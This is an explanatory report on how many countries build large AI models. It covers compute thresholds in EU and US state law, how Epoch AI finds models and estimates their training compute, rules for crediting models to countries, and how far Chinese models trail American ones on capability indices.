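# Which countries build large AI models, and which countries take part in AI governance forums

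## What counts as a large AI model and as taking part in a governance forum

A large AI model is a neural network, usually one that produces text or images, trained with a great deal of computing power. Companies and research institutes in a minority of countries build such models, and people in nearly every country use them or are affected by them. Since November 2023, governments have held a series of international summits on AI, and they also discuss AI governance in several standing bodies. The number of countries that build large models and the number that take part in governance forums both depend heavily on definitions. For example, definitions determine whether a country counts as a builder if its only candidate is one modest language model from 2024, and whether a government counts as taking part if it sent a junior minister to a summit but signed nothing.

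### Training compute

People usually measure a model's size by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, which makes big gaps look small. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP used a thousand times as much compute as one trained with 10^23.

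For most language models a short formula gives a decent approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the chunks of text, often a word or part of one, that the model processes in training. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the 6 comes from. (Epoch AI is a research group with a public database of more than 3,600 AI models.) Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error, takes about four more. So a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer runs through the same data twice, the tokens count twice. If a model uses only part of the network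 for each token, only the active parameters go into the formula.

Developers often don't disclose the number of parameters or tokens. Outsiders can then estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak the chips reached, which is typically 30 to 50% in big training runs. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, the developer reported only that training took about 2,500 chip-days on a known type of chip. Epoch AI assumed the chips reached 30% of their peak speed and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

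When a developer keeps its hardware secret, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores or second-hand reports, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4, and the error bars are wide. It labels its records "confident" (right within a factor of 3), "likely" (a factor of 10) or "speculative" (a factor of 30). The true value for a "likely" record of 2 × 10^23 could therefore be above or below a threshold of 10^23. Misclassifying one model would not affect whether the United States appears on the list, but it could wrongly add or remove a country with only one candidate.

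### The thresholds at 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26

The lowest threshold in common use is 10^23 FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) uses it for Epoch AI's list of "large-scale" models, and estimates that reaching it costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices. A government could easily afford that, but it would be a large expense for a university department.

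The European Commission uses the same number in its official interpretation of European law. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose this figure because it is typical of models with about a billion parameters trained on a lot of data. Its examples show that training compute is only loosely related to model size. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while one with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above it.

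Epoch AI's list and the European criterion also cover different kinds of model. Epoch AI's threshold is based only on compute, so a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP counts as large-scale. Under the Commission's guidelines, the same model is not general-purpose because it does one narrow job. A country could therefore count as a builder by Epoch AI's standard but have no models to regulate under the European one.

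The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP. The term means that the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could do damage across the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

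State AI laws in California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's law, signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models above that figure. The law firm Davis Polk describes the threshold in New York's RAISE Act as identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the same number for Illinois, with heavier duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the figure matches the earlier reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

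| Training compute (FLOP) | Model or threshold |
|---|---|
| 7 × 10^18 | The original "transformer" of 2017, ancestor of today's language models |
| 8.1 × 10^21 | ImageGPT (2020) |
| **10^23** | Epoch AI's "large-scale" line; EU indicator of a general-purpose model |
| 3.8 × 10^24 | Falcon-180B, the largest downloadable model on Epoch AI's list in April 2024 |
| 6.3 × 10^24 | The worked case: 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens |
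| **10^25** | EU presumption of systemic risk |
| **10^26** | California, New York and Illinois laws |

The three states call any model above their threshold a "frontier model". Epoch AI uses the same term for models that ranked in the top five by training compute when they were released, so its threshold rises as models grow. In ordinary speech, "the frontier" means the most capable models of the moment, regardless of how much compute they used.

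A fixed threshold, by contrast, gets easier to pass every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold about every 18 months. Each generation of chips also delivers more operations per dollar, so a given amount of compute gets cheaper. The first models above 10^23 operations were two versions of the Go-playing program AlphaGo in 2017. Rahman and colleagues could confirm 81 such models by April 2024, and by May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 that had probably passed the threshold.

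The higher thresholds face the same pressure. In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. When Illinois passed its law in July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* still referred to "only a handful". Growth may have been slower than projected, or developers may have disclosed less.

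The European Commission has the power to adjust the 10^25 threshold as technology changes, and says it has a duty to do so. But Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one.

A country that first passes 10^23 in 2026 reaches a level that the leaders reached in 2017, and that level is a thousandth of the compute that American state laws treat as the frontier. The number of builder countries at a fixed threshold can therefore keep rising even as most of them fall further behind the leaders.

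### Training, adapting and hosting

Training a model from scratch means starting with random parameter values. It requires data, chips, engineers and a willingness to pay for failed runs. It is cheaper to take a model that someone else has trained and train it further, for example on text in a national language. This is possible because many developers publish their models' weights (the trained parameters), which anyone can download and run. Such models are called open-weight, and they made up 38 of the 81 models on Epoch AI's April 2024 list.

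If a national laboratory downloads the 70-billion-parameter model from the worked case and trains it on another 500 billion tokens, it is not obvious whether the country has built a large model. The extra training takes 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the large-scale threshold on its own but only a thirtieth of the compute the original developer used.

Definitions differ on how to count further training of an existing model. Epoch AI records compute for later fine-tuning separately from the main training figure, and its 2025 projection counts a base model and its further-trained versions as one model. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 therefore count once, since R1 is a further-trained V3. Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.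 In this case that would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times what the laboratory used. According to Davis Polk, the threshold in New York's RAISE Act includes both the original training run and later training on top of it. On a plain reading, a small laboratory that adapts somebody else's 10^26 FLOP model and offers the result in New York could therefore count as a frontier developer.

The European and Epoch AI approaches seem more accurate for deciding which countries can build large models. Adapting a model takes skill and can produce one that serves speakers of the local language much better than the original. But a country that adapts a model still depends on a foreign developer to do the expensive part and to keep publishing weights.

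Dependence can be harder to see in distillation, where a developer trains a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. The European Commission's guidelines let developers leave out the compute used for the stronger model when they count the new model's compute. A distilled model can therefore appear to have been built independently with modest compute, even though much of its ability comes from a model that someone else paid to train.

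A country can host the chips used to train a model without building the model itself. Cheap electricity, land and a friendly government may attract data centres full of advanced processors. If a foreign company owns or rents those processors and trains its own model on them, the host country gains tax revenue, some jobs and perhaps legal leverage over the site. Under European law, a model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, wherever the chips are located.

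### Four ways to take part, and four kinds of forum

A country can be invited to an international forum, attend it, endorse its outcome or be a member, and none of these guarantees the next. An invitation shows that the host wanted the country to attend. Attendance shows that the government thought it worth sending someone, though a country counts as present whether it sends a president or a deputy ambassador. A government endorses the outcome by putting its name to a declaration, which usually has no legal force. It can attend and decline to endorse, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris in 2025, and some hosts let governments add their names afterwards. Membership is continuing and normally brings a seat at later meetings, and often a vote or a say over the agenda, whether or not the member uses them.

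How much these words mean depends on the forum. At a host-invited summit, such as those in the AI summit series, the host government draws up the guest list and largely sets the agenda, and the next host can change both. A club, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has admission rules, and existing members decide who else may join. The OECD is made up mostly of rich democracies, and its AI principles date from 2019.

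A treaty binds the states that ratify it. Signing mostly signals an intention to ratify, so a list of signatories can make a treaty seem to bind more states than it does. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty that states outside Europe can also join. A United Nations body may be open to all 193 member states, as is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025. Because no state needs an invitation, attendance is a weaker sign of influence there than in a small forum that selects its participants.

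The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park, England, on 1–2 November 2023. It continued in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, in Paris on 10–11 February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

This report covers both who builds large AI models and who takes part in governance forums because systems from a few countries affect people in all of them. Some governments can regulate foreign developers by setting conditions on access to their markets. The AI Act covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and Crowell & Moring note that the three American state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users there, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. A small or poor country can pass the same law, but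 a company may well leave its market rather than comply. Such a country still has the same needs as larger ones. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect many governments to want assurance that a model has passed proper safety tests before its release, and to want incident reports when a model does serious harm within their borders. A government with no domestic developer and no large market has to seek these things from other states, and it can use the forums to do so.

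## What model databases show about which countries build large models

Nearly all published counts of the countries that build large models rely on Epoch AI's database. A statistics website, Stanford University's yearly AI report and at least one independent chart-maker take their figures from it, then apply their own rules about which models to include and which country to credit. Agreement between these counts is therefore only weak evidence that they are right. If Epoch AI misses a model or overestimates its compute, the others repeat the error. When the counts disagree, it is usually because their rules differ.

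### How Epoch AI finds models

To compile the first list of large-scale models, in April 2024, Rahman and colleagues started with benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, because models with the most compute tend to score best. They checked the leading model on every benchmark with more than 100 results on the website Papers With Code, and every model on that site with at least a billion parameters. They also searched Hugging Face, a large public store of downloadable models, for models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads.

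They also ran web searches in 15 languages besides English, checking the first 100 results for three to six AI keywords in each. Chinese was one of the most productive languages, and searching Baidu for terms like "trillion parameter" turned up many models they had not found before. They then set up an automated search that covers five of the languages each month, so each language is searched once a quarter.

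The choice of languages could affect how many countries appear. The 15 include Hindi, Bengali, Urdu, Turkish and Persian, but not Polish, Ukrainian, Indonesian or Swahili. A country can still appear if its language is left out, as Poland and Ukraine both do on later lists. But if a developer announces a model only in Indonesian and never puts it on Hugging Face, Epoch AI could easily miss it.

No search would find every model. Companies that sell security or business software rarely describe the models inside their products, and a laboratory can keep a model secret. Conversely, a product may not have a large model of its own. Rahman and colleagues couldn't tell, for instance, whether the software company Salesforce had trained a model for its EinsteinGPT service or was using one of OpenAI's. It can also be unclear whether a national chatbot runs on its developer's own model.

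A model also needs a compute figure to be listed. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues listed 81 models confirmed to have passed 10^23 FLOP and, in a separate table, 86 others that might have passed it but whose developers had published too little to tell.

### How Epoch AI estimates compute

When a developer doesn't report its training compute, Epoch AI prefers to estimate it from parameters and tokens rather than from chips and running time, because the second method usually requires guessing how close the chips came to their peak speed.

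Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives an example of evidence that qualifies for the "confident" label: a laboratory discloses in a technical paper that it ran 30,000 H100 chips (a type of Nvidia processor) for 45 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so the run would take almost 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. If the same numbers came from a detailed leak or from an engineer talking on a podcast, the label would be "likely".

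When a developer discloses nothing useful, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it takes models whose compute it knows and fits a curve relating compute to score. The curve is S-shaped because scores start near the minimum, rise with compute and level off near the maximum. Epoch AI then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score. If it has estimates from several benchmarks, it uses the median.

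A curve fitted to old models overestimates the compute used for a new one, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute. For its estimates of models from 2024, Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting the curve only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, estimating each model's compute from a fit to the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was too high by a factor of 4.6. The method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24. When Epoch AI left the whole Llama 3 family out of the fit, it estimated 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the middle model of the three, which used 6.3 × 10^24.

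Those last two errors were overestimates, and each would have wrongly put a model above the 10^25 threshold. No model in the seven test cases Epoch AI lists was wrongly placed below it. Seven cases is a small sample, but the pattern fits the known weakness of the method.

### Nineteen states at 10^23 FLOP

At the lowest threshold, 19 states counted as builders in August 2026: Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, China, Finland, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Poland, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They appear in the data behind *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), a chart that the statistics website Our World in Data regularly updates from Epoch AI's database. Hong Kong, which is part of China, has its own entry.

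The 19 countries on Epoch AI's list are about a tenth of the UN's 193 member states. Nine are in Europe, if Russia counts as European, and seven are in Asia, including the Middle East. The other three are the United States, Canada and Australia. No country in Africa or Latin America is on the list, although Epoch AI searched in Spanish, Portuguese, French and Arabic. The list includes only five of the European Union's 27 members.

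The 19 countries are those where someone has built at least one model above 10^23 FLOP since 2019. A country that trained one such model in 2022 and then stopped would still be counted, so some of the 19 may have no developer working at that scale today.

Rahman and colleagues had confirmed 81 large-scale models by April 2024. Developers in the United States had built 43 of them, those in China 19 and the United Kingdom 6. Ten came from eight other countries: two each from France and the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Finland, Germany, Israel, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The remaining three were multinational. In total, 11 countries had a large-scale model of their own.

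Yet the same article describes the 81 models as coming from 18 countries. The other seven countries were presumably included for work they shared with other countries. Two of the three multinational models came from Google DeepMind, which is British and American, so most or all of the seven seem to be included because of a single large collaboration.

The August 2026 list includes all 11 countries that had their own model in 2024, plus eight others: Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and Ukraine. Some growth is likely as compute gets cheaper, but the rise from 11 to 19 probably overstates it. Our World in Data says it credits every country where a model's researchers have an affiliation, so some of the eight may be listed for a share in another country's model. Compared with the 18 countries of 2024, the list has grown by only one.

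The number of large models has grown much more than the number of countries building them. According to Epoch AI's page on large-scale models by country, with data to about September 2025, the United States accounted for over half of known models and China for a quarter, compared with 53% and 23% in April 2024. Over the same period, the European Union's count rose from 4 to 45 and the United Kingdom's from 6 to 42. Part of the British increase may come from how Epoch AI classifies Google DeepMind's models.

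### Four countries at 10^25 FLOP

Most of these countries drop out of the count when the threshold is a hundred times higher. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers headquartered in the United States built 26 of them, while those in China built 4, France 2 and Saudi Arabia 1.

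OpenAI built eight of the American models, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI and Inflection built two each, and Nvidia built one. The Chinese models are ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and two versions of Zhipu's GLM-4. Both French models come from Mistral. The Saudi model is Metabrain, from the state oil company Aramco.

The United States and China are certainly above the threshold, France probably is, and Saudi Arabia may or may not be. Epoch AI gives its high-precision label to nine of the 33 estimates, six for American models and three for Chinese ones. Its estimates for the French and Saudi models are low-precision. The estimate for Metabrain is 1.1 × 10^25, so Saudi Arabia would be off the list if the true figure were just 10% lower. The older of the two Mistral models has the same estimate, which Epoch AI worked out from the cost of training and the rental price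 of chips. The estimate for the newer one is higher, at 2.1 × 10^25, but its margin above the threshold is no larger than the average error of the benchmark method, which Epoch AI used for part of that estimate.

Ten of the American models have the lowest grade, "speculative", and Epoch AI gives no numerical estimate for most of them. It reasons that OpenAI's o1 must be above the threshold because it probably builds on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and because OpenAI has the chips. It compares the output of video generators with that of Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and judges that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 look better and have richer developers. This reasoning is fairly loose, but the United States would easily head the list without these ten models.

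Epoch AI also searched some companies more thoroughly than others. It reviewed every recent release from seven developers known to have enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Six of the seven are American. It looked only briefly at other organisations already in its database, and relied on leaderboards, including two that focus on China, to find the rest. It also listed 22 models that it believed were below 10^25, though it couldn't rule out that they were above it. Two of these, the video generators Kling and Seedance, are Chinese, so the count of four for China could be too low.

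Small changes in the training compute threshold change how many countries have a model above it. The highest estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for a French model and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for a Chinese one, so only the United States and China have models above three times the EU threshold, and only the United States has any above four times.

| Threshold | Date of data | Builder countries |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 FLOP | August 2026 | 19 states, plus Hong Kong |
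| At least 10^25 FLOP | Mid-2025 | 4: United States (26 models), China (4), France (2), Saudi Arabia (1) |
| At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Mid-2025 | 2: United States, China |
| At least 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Mid-2025 | 1: United States |
| The seven highest estimates | December 2026 | 1: United States |

The list of 33 is now well over a year old, so the count of four countries is best treated as a mid-2025 figure. The count for December 2026 is probably higher. A developer that was at 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 and kept pace with the growth of the largest training runs would have reached 10^25 by the end of 2026, and developers in several countries may have done so.

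Our World in Data reported on 2 December 2026 that the seven notable models with the highest compute estimates all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is only about twice the estimate for xAI's Grok-3, which came out 19 months earlier. At the growth rate Epoch AI assumed in its 2025 projection, the record would have risen about elevenfold in that time. Growth at the top may have slowed, or the model trained with the most compute may have no estimate because its developer hasn't disclosed enough to make one. About half of Epoch AI's 1,102 notable models have no compute figure, and many of those are among the newest leading models.

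### Notable models in 2025

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts a different set of models, only those that Epoch AI's staff select by hand as notable. For 2025, it credits the United States with 50, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each.

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* defines a model as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best result so far on a recognised benchmark, or major historical importance. A model also qualifies if its training cost is at least a million dollars or 1% of that of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Epoch AI's staff can add other models at their discretion.

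The cost threshold rises with the leaders' spending. If the most expensive model had cost $500 million, a national laboratory would have to spend $5 million to qualify by cost alone. A competent model that serves speakers of one language may fail every other test, since it's unlikely to set a world record or attract thousands of citations. In May 2025, Epoch AI placed 324 models above 10^23 FLOP and considered only 156 of them notable.

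Chinese models have also historically been less likely to meet the notability criteria, so Epoch AI used its wider database when it studied China's growth in training compute. The ratio of 50 to 30 therefore probably understates China's output, at least in number of models.

The smaller totals depend on very few organisations. LG AI Research accounts for four notable models in 2025, so South Korea ranks third almost entirely because of one company. Europe had two, presumably the French one and the British one. Germany, Poland, Finland, Switzerland, Bulgaria and Ukraine are all on the 10^23 list, but apparently none had a notable model that year. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 19, 12 and 11 of the world's 95 notable models.

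Comparing counts from different editions of the AI Index can be badly misleading, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database. The 2025 edition lists 15 notable Chinese models for 2024, and the 2026 edition lists 30 for 2025. Despite this apparent doubling, the 2026 edition reports that releases fell in every major area between 2024 and 2025. China's total for 2024 must therefore have risen above 30 by 12 February 2026, when Stanford HAI took the snapshot for the 2026 edition.

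The 2025 figures will probably rise in the same way. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months, and the snapshot came six weeks after the end of the year. The lag is likely to be worst for models from countries that the English-language press rarely covers. Growth in a country's output is best measured using figures for all years from the same edition.

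### Which country gets the credit

Four rules are used to assign the models in the same database to countries. A model trained jointly by a Swiss university, a Singaporean institute and an American company could therefore be assigned differently depending on the rule.

| Counted by | Rule | Credit for the joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Developers from different countries make a model "multinational" | None of the three countries |
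| Our World in Data | Every country where the researchers have an affiliation counts | One model each |
| Stanford HAI | A country counts if at least one author works at an institution there | One model each |
| Poleg | The model's compute is split equally | A third of the compute each |

If Switzerland had no other large model, Our World in Data would count it as a builder country, but Epoch AI would not. Poleg, who publishes the chart collection *Old/New*, uses the equal split so that no compute is counted twice. His August 2026 chart shows the United States and China with nearly all the estimated compute in the notable set. Rules for sharing credit can hardly change that result, but it too leaves out models without compute figures.

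Models from multinational companies are harder to assign to a country than those from joint projects. Epoch AI assigns a company's models to the country of its headquarters, and warns that this may understate the work of people elsewhere. Google DeepMind is the hardest case. Rahman and colleagues classified DeepMind as British until it merged with Google's other main AI laboratory in April 2023, and Google DeepMind's models as multinational after that. Applying this rule to the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP would remove Google's six from the American total, leaving the United States with 20. Crediting both countries instead would let the United Kingdom join the list as a fifth country, with six models, more than China.

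Headquarters seem the better guide for this report's question, because a company's head office decides what to train and where to release it, and its home government has the most direct legal authority over it. But a count by headquarters shows little about where the skilled people are. Judged by where those people are, the United Kingdom clearly builds large models.

The stated rules don't always match the data either. Our World in Data says that a joint model adds to the count of each country involved, but its list includes an entry called "Multinational", and its short description of the chart refers to the location of the "primary organization". Under Stanford HAI's rule, one author should be enough for a country to get credit. Google released 12 notable models in 2025, and Google DeepMind has its main office in London, so an author-by-author count would probably credit the United Kingdom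 with more than one model. In practice, credit often seems to depend on the country where the organisation is registered.

### India's absence from the list

India is missing from the list of 19, although Indian developers have announced large language models. Epoch AI has probably not overlooked the whole country, because its search included Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, which are major languages of India, and Indian companies usually publish in English.

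A lack of published detail is a more likely explanation. A model with 7 billion parameters passes 10^23 FLOP only if its developer trains it on at least about 2.4 trillion tokens. If the developer publishes the parameter count but not the token count, the model could be on either side of the threshold. The model may also have started from someone else's weights, in which case Epoch AI records the further training separately, or it may be too recent to be listed. Other countries could be missing for any of these reasons.

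The list may therefore leave out a country whose developers disclose too little, or include one whose only link to a large model is an institution that joined a project led by others. Nineteen is a reasonable central estimate, but a careful count using a single rule could easily be several countries higher or lower.

### Estimates of compute that were too high

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's Claude models have typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

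*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic confirmed its figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, had earlier estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 50,000 H100 chips' worth. After Anthropic's announcement, Nesov lowered this guess to about 25,000 chips. Nesov also noted that the word "most" in the statement allows for the possibility that the largest Claude models used more than 10^26 FLOP.

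Training compute is hard to estimate partly because it is measured in operations. A chip can do at least twice as many operations a second when training with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI counts both kinds equally. An outsider who knows exactly how many chips a company used, and for how long, can still be wrong by a factor of two after guessing the wrong number format. Nesov's revision included a switch from 8-bit to 16-bit training.

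Anthropic knows its own figures, so its statement is good evidence about its own models but weaker evidence about other companies' models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. If Anthropic is right, outsiders' estimates for OpenAI or Google may be more accurate than their estimates for Anthropic.

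The benchmark method would be expected to err in this direction, though. Epoch AI had run into the same problem with Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, and declined to estimate that model's compute from its benchmark scores because improvements in training methods since the older models would have made the estimate too high. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, within a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26, so the lower half of that range now looks more plausible.

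The United States would stay on every list even if all of Anthropic's models dropped below 10^25 FLOP, because 21 other American models would remain above it. China would also keep its place, since three of its four estimates come from known parameters and training data. France's place is less certain, because both of its estimates rest on indirect evidence.

McCandlish argued that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss some highly capable models, and said that Anthropic had since June 2026 recommended lowering it to 10^25. On the mid-2025 list, only Grok-3 and possibly Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26, and both are American. A threshold of 10^25 would also cover Chinese and French developers and perhaps a Saudi one. If a developer in any country learned to train as efficiently as Anthropic, it could build a model close to the frontier and still rank far down a list ordered by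 compute.

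## What capability tests show about who is at the frontier

Test results measure what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. By this measure, the United States is at the frontier and China is roughly three to eight months behind, depending on the test and the date. France and the United Arab Emirates also have models on a current index, at least six months behind the frontier.

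### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many tests

According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, models tend to max out a benchmark within one to three years, and after that it can't separate a good model from a better one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model doesn't need to be tested on all 41, because many models have been tested on several, and their scores show which benchmarks are harder. If the same models average 90% on one benchmark and 30% on another, a score of 50% counts for more on the second.

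*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, sets out the statistical model behind the index. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise from there. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above should score 88%. Epoch AI looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known results.

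Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are meaningful only relative to one another. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that Epoch AI fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scales all other scores to those two. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

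Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record score of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166. All three companies have their headquarters in the United States.

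### How points become months

Epoch AI found that, from 2023 to December 2025, every model at the frontier of the index came from the United States. Chinese models were 7 months behind on average, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

To get these figures, Epoch AI took the best Chinese score on each day and looked for the last date when the leading American model was no better. It treated scores within one point as equal. In mid-December 2025, for example, the best Chinese models scored about 145. OpenAI's o3 had raised the top American score to about 147 in April, and no Chinese model had matched it, so China was eight months behind. The 14-month gap came in the spring of 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

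Google DeepMind is a borderline case here too. Its Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score at the end of 2025. The data behind this estimate list the model under both the United States and the United Kingdom, which would put the United Kingdom at the frontier, but Epoch AI's later data list it only under the United States.

The seven-month average does not cover 2026, but Epoch AI's scores for January to May 2026 allow a rough update. The best Chinese score among them was 151.6, for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Gemini 3 Pro, an American model, had clearly passed that level in November 2025, so by the same rule China was about six months behind at the end of May 2026.

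A gap in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. The American record rose from 126 (GPT-4) to 150 (GPT-5) in 29 months, then to 174 in another 15. An eight-point gap equaled almost ten months of progress at the earlier pace and equals about five at the later one. China's lag in months could therefore shrink even if its gap in points stayed the same.

### Why Stanford's AI Index found almost no gap

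Stanford's AI Index reached a very different conclusion for the same period. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that China appears to have "nearly erased" the American lead. American and Chinese models had traded places at the top several times since early 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7%.

The percentage probably comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. With ratings near 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Several models answer many of the users' questions well, so a more capable model may gain few extra votes. The ECI gives more weight to success on hard benchmarks, where the leaders still differ.

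In mid-March 2026, the best American model on the ECI was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7, and the best Chinese one was Kimi K2.5, at 148.2. That is a lead of 6%, or about seven months by Epoch AI's rule. A percentage lead means very little on a scale like this, because the zero point is arbitrary. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the American lead would become 20%, even though the order of the models and the gaps between them would stay the same.

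Capability measures can differ widely, as they did for DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. According to Lynch, R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. On the ECI, it was about two points behind OpenAI's o3-mini, released eleven days later, and the error ranges of the two scores overlapped. On a third index, R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models at its release.

Ordinary users may notice little difference between the best American and Chinese models, even though American models can handle tasks of a given difficulty months before Chinese ones. The ECI is the better guide to which countries are at the frontier.

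### How far behind open-weight models are

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed, meaning users can reach them only through the developer's service. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is therefore a fairly good stand-in for China's lag behind the United States, and people measure the open-weight lag more often.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The index works on the same statistical principle as the ECI. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, the highest among open-weight models, which anyone can download. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the frontier. Among open-weight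 models, China therefore led the United States by about three months.

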